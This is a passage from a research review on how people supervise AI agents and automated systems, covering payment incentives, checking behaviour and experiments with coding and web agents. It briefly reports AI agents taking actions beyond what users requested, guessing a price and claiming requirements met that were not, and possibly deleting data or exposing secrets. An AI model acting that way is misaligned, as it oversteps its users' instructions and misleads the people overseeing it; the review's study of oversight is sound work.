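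Buchanan and Hickman found that people who were told whether ChatGPT or a person had written a paragraph bought more checks than people who had to guess. Those who were told were equally sceptical of ChatGPT and human authors, so the label apparently made them doubt their own ability to spot errors more than it made them distrust AI. Those who had to guess trusted a paragraph more when they thought a person had written it than when they thought ChatGPT had.

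A check in this experiment has a known price in money and always works, which is rare in this field. This also makes supervision unusually simple, because participants don't have to search for the error, decide how long to search, or neglect another task. The treatment changed what participants knew about the author but did not change the price of a check. Randomising the price would show how quickly checking falls as the price rises.

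*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), a trial by Maxwell Chupak, Alexander Loeb and Michael Makowsky, will vary the penalty for errors. In it, 400 people will count objects in pictures under time limits, with and without an AI that is right two thirds of the time. A correct answer earns 25 cents, and a wrong one costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Someone who always followed the AI would therefore earn an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per picture. The software records separately whether people look at the AI's answer and whether they use it, and participants later bid for access to the AI. The registration lists no results.

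### When money changed behaviour

The table sorts the experiments that varied payment or effort and measured both what people did and how accurate they were.

| Experiment | What varied | Effect on checking or effort | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | Bonus for deciding alone | Far fewer AI labels accepted | About one point either way, possibly chance |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents won or lost per answer | Fewer requests for AI advice | 5 to 7 points higher with AI |
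| Laux and colleagues | £3 for reaching a target | 27% more time per image | 2 points higher, mainly with precise rules |
| Jain and colleagues | An hour's pay for reaching a target | More time per sentence | No significant overall change |
| Beck and colleagues | Typing a correction | Fewer figures rejected | 2 points higher, or no change with controls |
| Beck and colleagues | 75p for the top 10% | No meaningful change | No meaningful change |

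Behaviour changed most when the payment depended on an act that people could choose to perform, such as clicking to decide alone. Such payments are also the easiest to exploit. Paying for results led people to spend more time in two experiments, but the extra time reliably improved accuracy only where annotators had precise rules to apply. The film questions were different because people could improve without extra skill, just by ignoring bad advice. The one incentive that changed nothing was small, and most people had little chance of earning it.

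Extra time is weak evidence of extra checking. Only Jain and colleagues paid people for results in a task where participants could check AI output against outside evidence, and they recorded how long participants took, not which sources participants opened. All six comparisons changed the reward for care or the effort of objecting. None varied how much participants could earn by doing something else, so they don't show how much checking people would give up for a better-paid task.

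## Supervising AI agents that write code or use a computer

An annotator or fact-checker judges one answer at a time, while someone supervising an AI agent oversees a task with many steps, such as opening web pages, editing files and running commands. A mistake at any step can make the later steps wrong too. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 30-step task without a mistake only about 74% of the time.

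A supervisor can watch the agent live, approve or reject single actions, or review the result afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing results alone can't reliably catch errors, so people also have to supervise while the agents run. Some harm never shows up in the result. An agent can delete data or expose a secret while writing code that looks good, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*.

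### Defects that passed the tests

The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed code after an agent had written it. Each task called for one short Python function. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the function only once it passed automated tests, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

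In one task, the function had to add up customers' charges and subtract their refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. In another, the function had to merge overlapping class times, and the agent's version also merged classes that ran back to back.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The share ranged from 8% on the class times task to 75% on the refunds task. Their average confidence that the code met the requirements stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5 on every task. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect.

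They had rarely skipped checking altogether.

| What participants did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

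Dissanayake and colleagues measured perceived, behavioural and effective oversight, and the last two differed greatly here. Participants went beyond the required tests in 92% of cases, so a researcher who only counted checks would have found almost no complacency. Similarly, some control-room participants opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness predicted whether they had fixed a hidden defect better than their confidence did. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers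 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

### Care after a visible failure

Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the agent's code had visibly failed the tests on the previous task, but in only 1 of 11 cases when one task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful but that the effect fades quickly. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 cases came from six people.

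The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Participants fixed about 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure. If their extra care had just worn off, they should have returned to roughly that rate, but they fixed only 9%. One correct result may have made them more trusting than they were at the start, but with six people, chance is at least as good an explanation.

A more lasting change came after participants saw, at the halfway point, how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap in the tasks. But everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

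### Reviewing an agent's work on the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with employees of a large technology company. Participants supervised an agent that browses the web and runs code. Their interface, Magentic-UI, showed a record of the agent's actions.

In the first study, 12 people ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

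The researchers then tried shorter summaries of the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries were used on different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, which suggests that reviewing the process can mislead people.

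For the final study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong, with about five minutes per answer. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary record and 77.1% with this new interface, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface and rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one.

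The new interface also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 with the old interface. The list of requirements showed a green tick beside any that the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false, which may have reassured them. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

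### Watching live and approving single actions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied live supervision on manipulative web pages. They built 16 websites, each with one trick, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Twenty-two people did half the tasks themselves. For the rest, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent. They let the video run to approve the agent's actions or skipped to reject them.

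Tang and colleagues write that supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of 16 tasks. Their figures show an improvement in only ten. In four tasks, everyone avoided the trick whether supervising or working alone, and in the other two, people did worse when supervising. On average, people avoided 72% of the tricks when working alone and about 85% when supervising.

Some of that improvement came from the agent itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 tricks, and six of the ten improvements were on those pages. On the other five pages, where it had stopped to ask the user what to do, people supervising the agent avoided the trick about 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. Supervisors often avoided it by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. This is a sensible precaution, but participants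 lost nothing by quitting in the experiment, whereas someone who needs a train ticket can't always give up.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention to what the agent was doing. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. The difference is small, and people may have had less to notice when the agent avoided a trick.

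Supervisors who approve actions one by one can stop each mistake, but they let many through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action allowed about 40% of the actions that exceeded the request.

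Other participants first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved the action when the request came. Fewer interruptions did not make people more selective, but the two groups' systems differed in several ways, and Yan did not isolate the effect of the number of requests.

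### How developers ration review

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started, when they restricted what it could do, agreed on a plan and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent as it worked, and most of what they described as supervision was reviewing the finished code.

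How closely developers reviewed the agent's code depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild". This difference fits the checking rule, because a mistake in a prototype does much less harm.

Developers also took shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, skimmed its output or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. People who rely on passing tests in this way would miss the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Developers also tended to trust the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know. If errors are more likely in those cases, there is more reason to check, but checking is also less useful to someone who wouldn't recognise an error.

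Dhanorkar and colleagues note that monetary and computing costs mattered little in these decisions. Most participants worked at well-resourced technology companies, 12 of them at the researchers' own, and had generous allowances for using AI. Time still mattered, and several participants complained that they had to review the code again after each fix in case the agent had changed something else.

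Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues combined 18 interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, who said their scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers warn that someone who keeps approving the same request may be tired of it rather than happy with it. Both studies rely on what people say they do.

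### Would checking less have earned more?

Participants in the three laboratory projects could not have earned more by checking less. Dissanayake and colleagues compensated participants for their time, Tang and colleagues paid $25 an hour, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mention no payment. Checking less saved effort and perhaps time, but if an hourly rate covers the actual time worked, a slow, careful supervisor earns slightly more than a hasty one.

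They also faced no penalty for missing an error. One of the programmers said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't seem to deserve much effort. The designs make the work of supervision realistic, but they resemble a choice between supervising and earning much less than the experiments that paid for accuracy do.

The interview and survey studies did not pay participants to supervise agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues gave each developer a $40 gift card for an interview, Wu and colleagues offered $6 for a completed survey, and Salerno and colleagues paid nothing. The developers' salaries and deadlines may well reward speed over checking, but none of these studies measured that.

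### A version with money at stake

The coding task could be adapted to test directly how people trade supervision against pay. Programmers would receive a series of functions written by an agent, all of which pass the visible tests, and would know what share contain a hidden defect. They could hand over each function whenever they liked and spend the time saved on another task that pays a steady rate. They would lose a fixed amount from a starting balance for each defect they let through.

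The existing results suggest rough values. Participants spent about five minutes longer on the defects they fixed than on those they missed. When they tested a risk that was relevant to the task, they went on to fix the defect in 26 of 40 cases, or 65%. Suppose a quarter of the functions are defective and each miss costs $5. A careful check then saves

0.25 × 0.65 × $5 ≈ $0.81

on average. Five minutes of checking are worth it only if the other task pays less than about 16 cents a minute. Someone who can earn 5 cents a minute elsewhere should check every function, and someone who can earn 30 cents should check none.

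The researcher would randomly vary the pay for the other task between batches of functions and keep everything else the same. How quickly checking falls as that pay rises would show how much supervision people give up for money. The researcher should also record whether each check could have exposed the defect, to distinguish unwillingness to check from lack of skill.

The 16-cent threshold would not suit everyone. If a beginner's careful checks succeed only 17% of the time, each five-minute check saves about 21 cents on average, while other work at just 5 cents a minute would earn 25 cents in the same time. The researcher could measure each person's success rate and speed in a practice round that requires careful checking, and use them to calculate a personal benchmark.

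For live supervision, the benchmark could come from *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), which models how often an agent should pause for confirmation. The model weighs the time each check takes against the time lost redoing the steps that follow an error. In an experiment with 48 people, pausing at the recommended points cut task completion time by about 14% compared with checking only at the end. The software chose when to pause in that experiment, whereas participants in a test of supervision against pay would choose for themselves. The researcher could convert the model's minutes into money using the pay rate for the other task.

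## Whether the payments create the intended trade-off

An experiment like the one just proposed charges participants one amount for checking and another for missing a failure, but other things may also affect their choices. The sums may be too small to care about, checking may be tiring, and some people may doubt that the money is real. Any of these can make people seem more careless or more careful than they would be if they considered only the payments.

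### Small sums and flat payoffs

In the earlier example, a gauge fails once per 100 minutes on average. The participant loses 2 cents for each minute a failure goes unnoticed and pays 1 cent for each look, so the best policy is to look every ten minutes. The table gives approximate average losses per hour for other intervals.

| Minutes between looks | Cost of looking | Loss from unnoticed failures | Total | Excess over the minimum |
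|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12¢ | 3¢ | 15¢ | 3¢ |
| 10 | 6¢ | 6¢ | 12¢ | 0¢ |
| 20 | 3¢ | 12¢ | 15¢ | 3¢ |
| 30 | 2¢ | 18¢ | 20¢ | 8¢ |

Someone who looks every 20 minutes makes half as many checks as they should and takes twice as long to notice a failure. A researcher who counted checks would call this serious complacency, but it costs the participant 3 cents an hour. In general, looking *k* times too rarely or *k* times too often multiplies the smallest possible loss by

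½ × (*k* + 1/*k*).

That adds only about 8% when *k* = 1.5. Psychologists call this a flat maximum. In *Feedback effects on cost–benefit learning in perceptual categorization*, Maddox and Bohil credit the idea to Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards.

Economists have argued over a similar problem in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bids in the laboratory seemed to contradict the standard theory. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that researchers had measured how far bids were from the predicted ones. He thought it more natural to measure how much expected money the bidders had given up, and by that measure he found the evidence too weak to reject the theory. In a comment with the same main title, Cox, Smith and Walker disputed his premise and noted that he had re-examined only a small part of their evidence.

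The money participants give up shows whether they had much reason to do better, and the number of checks shows how long failures would go unnoticed. When payoffs are so flat that participants hardly care about the few cents at stake, they should err in both directions. If nearly everyone errs in the same direction, something else is probably influencing them.

Researchers can make the curve steeper without changing the best interval by raising both costs in the same proportion. If a look costs 10 cents and each minute a problem goes unnoticed costs 20, looking every ten minutes is still best, but looking every 20 minutes now costs 30 cents an hour more than that. The higher amounts also make the experiment more expensive to run.

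### What larger stakes change

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested much larger sums on 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students answered questions that people often get wrong, such as how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. Each student first answered some questions without a bonus, then others for a maximum bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income.

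The $1.30 bonus barely changed response times. The $130 bonus raised them by about 40% but significantly reduced errors in only one of six tasks, a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Error rates with the large bonus still ranged from 40% to 90%. Experimental economists and students who knew the field had expected each increase in pay to improve performance by about 25%.

Money helps more when a task mainly requires looking carefully. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed several experiments on visual tasks. In one, people judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls were red. They were right 67% of the time when a correct answer was worth a 5% chance of a cash prize, and 75% of the time when it was worth a 95% chance. Higher rewards also improved attention in tasks that involved recognising shapes and counting, but not clearly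 in judging angles. Noticing a pointer on a gauge probably resembles counting balls, while finding a hidden defect in code is closer to the reasoning questions. Larger penalties may therefore improve the first kind of supervision more than the second.

Evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes reduce over-reliance on AI advice. In one of the maze studies by Vasconcelos, 114 people over-relied on the AI less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Johnson's *Raising the Stakes* (2026) found the reverse when 52 people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of imaginary creatures. Those in the high-stakes group took longer over each decision when they had AI advice, but they also accepted more of its wrong diagnoses.

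Johnson changed three things at once. The high-stakes group could earn a larger bonus (£4.50 instead of £1.50), needed 90% accuracy instead of 75% to earn all of it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The AI was right in 70% of cases. If the bonus shrank steadily to zero below the target, participants who always followed the AI would have earned about £1 with low stakes and nothing with high stakes. The payment rule therefore gave the high-stakes group more reason to question the AI, so it is surprising that they deferred to it more.

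Very large bonuses can worsen performance. In an experiment in rural India described in the course notes *Incentives*, Ariely and colleagues offered people bonuses worth about a day's, two weeks' or five months' pay for tasks requiring memory, concentration and problem solving. Those offered five months' pay performed worst.

The timing of a reward matters too. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team had previously found that continuous rewards and punishments improved overall attention but did not stop it from declining during a session. They suggest that motivation may fall as the session goes on because less money is left to win or lose. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, money improved accuracy and reduced missed responses only when people's vigilance was already low.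 A short experiment may therefore understate how much pay affects someone who has been watching a screen for hours.

### Effort and boredom

A payment table usually includes the time a check takes but not the effort of concentrating. If avoiding that effort is worth *e* to the participant, a check is worthwhile only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *e*.

In the earlier example with a 5% failure rate, a six-second check saved 2.25 cents and took time worth 1 cent, for a net gain of 1.25 cents. A participant who would give up more than 1.25 cents (a rate of $7.50 an hour) to avoid those six seconds of concentration should skip the check. The usual benchmark would count this as checking too little, but the participant may have preferred the rest to the extra money.

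Kool and Botvinick, in *A Labor/Leisure Tradeoff in Cognitive Control* (2014), showed that people do give up rewards for rest. Participants divided 40 minutes as they liked between two tasks that used the same kind of face photographs. In the hard task, they pressed a button when a face matched the one shown three faces earlier, and they earned sweets for the time they spent on it. In the easy task, they pressed the button when the face was a child's, and earned nothing.

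A week or two later, the researchers halved the wage but added an upfront payment. Anyone who divided their time as before would earn the same total, but each minute of rest now meant giving up half as many sweets. On average, people spent 29% more time on the easy task and earned 6% less. In a second experiment, the wage doubled and the upfront payment shrank to match. People then rested 13% less and earned 9% more. Similar shifts appeared in a third experiment, where people had to divide their time in advance, so they weren't just stopping when they felt tired.

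Some participants did not want to rest. The first experiment's results exclude 11 of the 33 participants because they spent over 95% of the session on the hard task, and two more because they did almost none of it. The wage also didn't depend on accuracy, so the experiments measure willingness to attempt demanding work, not how carefully people did it.

The size and even the sign of *e* depend on the other task. If that task is harder than checking, looking at the gauge may be a welcome break, and people will check more than the benchmark recommends, but they will check less if the other task is more interesting. The students who gave up tracking to solve unpaid puzzles show that an activity can be attractive without pay. Boredom can also affect the quality of checks, since sustained attention can suffer when a task demands too little or too much, according to the review *Understanding vigilance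 and its decrement*.

Researchers can measure, rather than guess, how much pay people will give up to avoid effort. In the last maze study by Vasconcelos, people chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with both the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find the amount that made the two options equally attractive. People gave up about 19 more credits per maze, or roughly 2 cents, for an explanation drawn as a path on the maze than for one written out in words.

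The same method would work with a choice between rounds that require checking and rounds that don't. The researcher would have to offer the choice again late in the session, because Kool and Botvinick's results suggest that people mind extra effort more when they are already working hard.

### Harm to a real person

In most of these experiments, a missed failure hurts nobody else, so participants may check less than they would if other people could get hurt. Experiments on legal liability give some idea of how much this matters.

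Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, paired students in Jena. In each of five periods, student B faced a 5% chance of an accident that would take all their money. Student A could pay 1 unit, worth about 17 euro cents, to cut that chance to 1%. With no liability, A kept their own money whatever happened to B. Under strict liability, A had to compensate B as far as A's money allowed. Under negligence, A had to do so only if A had not paid for safety in that period.

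In *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking* (2013), Füllbrunn and Neugebauer gave students €1.50 per round, with a possible loss of €1. Each cent they spent on prevention, up to 50 cents, cut the chance of that loss by two percentage points. Students either bore their own losses in full or shared all losses equally in a group of four. With sharing, each cent spent saved the group 2 cents on average but saved the spender only half a cent.

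The table compares the results with what people should do if they care only about their own average pay. The first three rows give the share of decisions in which people paid for safety, and the last two give spending as a share of the maximum.

| Who bears the loss | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger, with no liability | 0% | 52% |
| The decision-maker, under strict liability | 100% | 67% |
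| The decision-maker, if negligent | 100% | 71% |
| A group of four, in equal shares | 0% | 57% |
| The decision-maker alone | 100% | 88% |

The 52% is more striking than the 67%. When the stranger had the smaller sum to lose, paying for safety in all five periods under strict liability left A only about 7 cents better off on average than never paying. With no liability, paying every time cost A about 82 cents. Students who described themselves as more selfish were less likely to pay when there was no liability, which suggests that students paid at least partly out of concern for the other person.

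Two details may limit how far this result applies to supervision. All participants decided as if they were A before learning their role, and knowing they might be B may have made them more sympathetic. Their choices also depended little on the size of the harm. With no liability, they paid in 49% of cases when B could lose 30 units and 55% when B could lose 50, a difference that was significant only in the second half of the experiment.

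Concern for others may also fade. In the groups that shared losses, the fitted trend in average spending fell from about 70% of the maximum in the first round to about 44% in the tenth. Students spent more after suffering a loss themselves but less after others in their group did. A short experiment with a real victim could therefore overstate how careful people would remain over months of work.

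Neither study compared a real victim with an imaginary one, so the effect of making harm real is still uncertain. Researchers could measure it by randomly deciding whether a missed failure takes money from another participant or only displays a message.

### Why participants can rarely lose real money

Ethics committees seldom allow researchers to take participants' own money, and an online participant who owed money could leave without paying. Researchers therefore usually deduct penalties from a balance they have provided. A participant with $5 left can lose at most $5, even if the stated penalty is larger.

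This limit matters most when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a miss must cost more than $11.11 to justify a one-cent check that catches 90% of errors. Someone with a $5 balance can't lose that much, so no penalty can justify the check unless the failure rate is above about 0.22%. Someone who has already lost the whole balance has no financial reason to check. A researcher who calculates the benchmark from the announced penalty will then mistake a sensible decision to skip checks for complacency.

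People may also be more careless with money they have just been given. Angelova and colleagues made students earn their starting balance by adding numbers for five minutes, and the two with the fewest correct answers in each group of 32 had to leave with €3. They did not compare earned with unearned money, so their study doesn't show whether earning the balance made anyone more careful.

### Instructions and the wish to please

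Participants often try to do what they think the experimenter wants. If the study is obviously about supervision, they will probably check more than the pay justifies.

Instructions can increase or reduce checking. Telling people to concentrate on flying, as in the original gauge experiment, should reduce it, while telling them to verify every diagnosis, as in the control-room studies, should increase it. Both instructions set priorities that the payments would otherwise have to set.

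People may also keep their own priorities when told to maximise their earnings. In *On the generality of optimal versus objective classifier feedback effects*, Bohil and Maddox describe tasks in which the categories carried different payoffs, so maximising accuracy did not maximise earnings. Although participants were instructed to maximise their reward, they put more weight on accuracy than was profitable. Someone with the same preference will check too often when checks cost money, because a check can only improve accuracy.

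Neutral wording can reduce these pressures. Angelova and colleagues wrote "event" instead of "accident" and never called anyone a victim. Researchers can also show each participant only one rate of pay. In the maze study that compared 1 cent with 50 cents, everyone saw both rates, and some may have guessed that they were supposed to try harder for the larger one.

### Doubts about the promised pay

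Some researchers announce a performance bonus and then pay everyone the same. Brandhorst and Kluge paid everyone €50, and Johnson paid all his participants the full £4.50 to be fair and told them about the deception afterwards. This doesn't bias the results if people believe the promise. If they suspect the bonus is guaranteed, they have less reason to check, and the experiment understates the effect of pay.

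Suspicion about the machine has the opposite effect, because people who think the researcher has planted failures will check more than they would at work. Many participants have been in enough experiments to be wary. Only 10 of the 256 students in Angelova and colleagues' main and pilot sessions were first-time participants. Anyone who learns that one bonus was fake may doubt the next.

The remedy is to pay what the instructions promise and to make sure participants believe they will be paid. Enke and colleagues chose a laboratory that forbids deception and reminded students of the possible bonus just before the main questions. Researchers who worry that unequal bonuses are unfair can raise the base pay.

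### Attitudes to risk

Under the pay-maximising benchmark, a certain loss of 5 cents and a 1% chance of losing $5 are equally bad. People who dislike risk will pay more than 5 cents to avoid that chance, so they will check more than the benchmark level, while people who enjoy risk will check less.

In Angelova and colleagues' strict-liability sessions with the smaller possible loss, students who called themselves risk-loving paid for safety in 46% of cases, compared with 77% for the rest. The gap was no smaller with no liability (30% and 70%), even though those students had none of their own money at risk. What students said about risk may therefore reflect general caution or concern for others as well as their attitude to financial risk. In Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's experiment, students who said they disliked risk spent more on prevention when they bore their own losses (a correlation of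 0.35), but not when the group shared them.

Paying participants in chances of winning a fixed prize, as in the ball-counting experiment, can reduce the problem. Each point adds one percentage point to the chance of winning. Under the standard economic theory of risky choice, everyone who wants the prize should then try to earn as many points as possible on average, whatever their attitude to risk. But participants have to understand another layer of rules.

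### Misunderstood payment rules

Confusion about the rules can look like a bias for or against checking. Suppose a fifth of participants are confused and check half of the items at random, while everyone else does what pays best. If never checking pays best, the group will check 10% of items and seem overcautious. If always checking pays best, the group will seem complacent because it will check only 90%.

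In the liability experiments, students chose some prevention where theory predicts none and too little where it predicts the maximum. Confusion may explain some of both gaps, although the students had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they could begin. A benchmark in the middle of the range, such as checking every ten minutes, makes it easier to tell confusion from carelessness because people can check either too often or too rarely.

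Simple rules and reminders help too. Enke and colleagues paid a fixed sum for an answer close enough to the correct one, partly because of evidence that people understand simple rules better than complex scoring formulas. In two of their film-question experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the rules with every question, which may keep people from forgetting them.

### How researchers choose and report pay

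*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI. Eight did not mention payment, and the review counts 88 as describing it. Of those 88, 47 offered both base pay and a bonus, and five mentioned only a bonus. That leaves 36 with base pay alone, although the review gives this figure as 41. Researchers seldom explained how they had chosen the amounts. Only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results, and only five discussed how the researchers had explained the incentives to participants.

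These gaps make it hard to interpret a finding that people relied too much on AI. If readers don't know what a correct answer was worth, they can't tell whether participants had a reason to check the AI's answers. The review covers only online workers, so it doesn't show whether studies of students or employees report pay any better.

Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers first state what the payment is meant to encourage, then set a fair base rate and decide whether a bonus would help. They also recommend testing the amounts in a pilot study, asking participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivating, and considering how the pay may have affected the results. The review includes a template for reporting these choices.

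Kaur and colleagues apply their advice to a published study of trip planning with AI. They consider paying participants only for being right when the AI is wrong, but reject the idea because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI without special encouragement. A bonus for checking would cause the same problem in a study of how much people choose to supervise.

The template covers base pay, the maximum bonus and the rule that links performance to pay. For experiments on supervision, it should also cover what participants could earn by not checking, how much checking would maximise their pay, and how much they would lose by doing half that amount.

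## Whether the results carry over to real supervision

Even with well-chosen payments, an experiment differs from a job. Participants usually spend an hour or two with a machine that fails every few minutes, while a real supervisor may spend years with one that hardly ever fails. Participants may also differ from the people who do such jobs, and in online studies some secretly get their answers from a chatbot.

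### Rare failures

Researchers make laboratory systems fail often because they can measure detection only when something goes wrong. Craig estimated in 1984 that in some inspection jobs a critical signal came up about once every two weeks.

Suppose a participant handles 60 cases an hour and a researcher wants to observe 100 failures, which is roughly enough to estimate a detection rate of 50% to within 10 percentage points.

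| Failure rate | Cases needed for 100 failures | Participant-hours | Chance of seeing any failure in one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 17 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 167 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,667 | 6% |

Comparing two rates of pay would double these hours. At $15 an hour, the hours in the last row would cost $25,000 for each group, and nearly all of that would go to people who never see a failure. At Craig's failure rate, one full-time worker would need almost four years to encounter 100 failures. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use. At that rate, 100 failures would take a billion hours.

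Researchers can avoid this problem by showing each participant a single failure, as some of the gauge experiments did. A hundred participants are then enough. But one failure in 60 cases is a rate of 1.7%, not 0.1%. Participants can't tell the difference until the failure happens, so the design fairly tests how people handle a first failure after an hour, but it provides little evidence about how they would handle a first failure after a year.

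The failure rate probably affects how likely people are to detect a failure. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 results from 29 publications on visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. When targets were rare, usually in 2 to 5% of images instead of about half, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.80 on a scale close to *d*. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. In experiments of this kind, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30 or 40% just because targets became rarer.

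Some of those extra misses are sensible. Suppose a person gets 84% of items right when half are targets. If only 2% are targets and both kinds of error are equally bad, then by the threshold formula from the alarm experiments, that person does best by missing about 83% of the targets, because reporting more items would cause too many false alarms. Real employers usually care more about misses than false alarms, so they would want a much lower threshold.

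People in these studies searched the images themselves, without an automated system. If supervisors react to rarity in the same way, detection rates measured with machines that fail in 10% of cases overstate how often supervisors would catch the failures of machines that fail in 0.1%. The shift may be smaller at work, though, because it was larger when people learned after every response whether they had been right, and they get that feedback often in laboratories but seldom at work.

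Evidence on much rarer targets comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for banned items. Mitroff and Biggs (2013) found in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the game supplied data from about 200 million trials, far more than a laboratory could pay for. But misses affected only the players' results in the game, so the data can't show how much harder people would look if a miss cost them money.

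Researchers could also plant failures in real work. Airports in many countries already do something similar, using software that inserts fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. But planted failures change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with planted targets made the students better at finding the other targets. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often that kind had been planted. Eye tracking suggested that students looked more towards shapes resembling the planted targets but did not inspect more items. This supports the worry that workers may learn to catch Yin and colleagues' planted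 errors and little else.

Adding supervisors may not help when failures are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a student experiment in which participants looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When cancerous cells made up 10% of the images, participants missed 51.1% of them, even though the experimenters had announced the percentage. A majority vote of seven people missed slightly more, because voting magnifies an error that most people make. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the real work but raised it to 50% in the practice images that gave feedback. People then missed fewer cancerous cells, so an employer can influence detection without changing how often the real targets occur.

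### An hour in the laboratory and months at work

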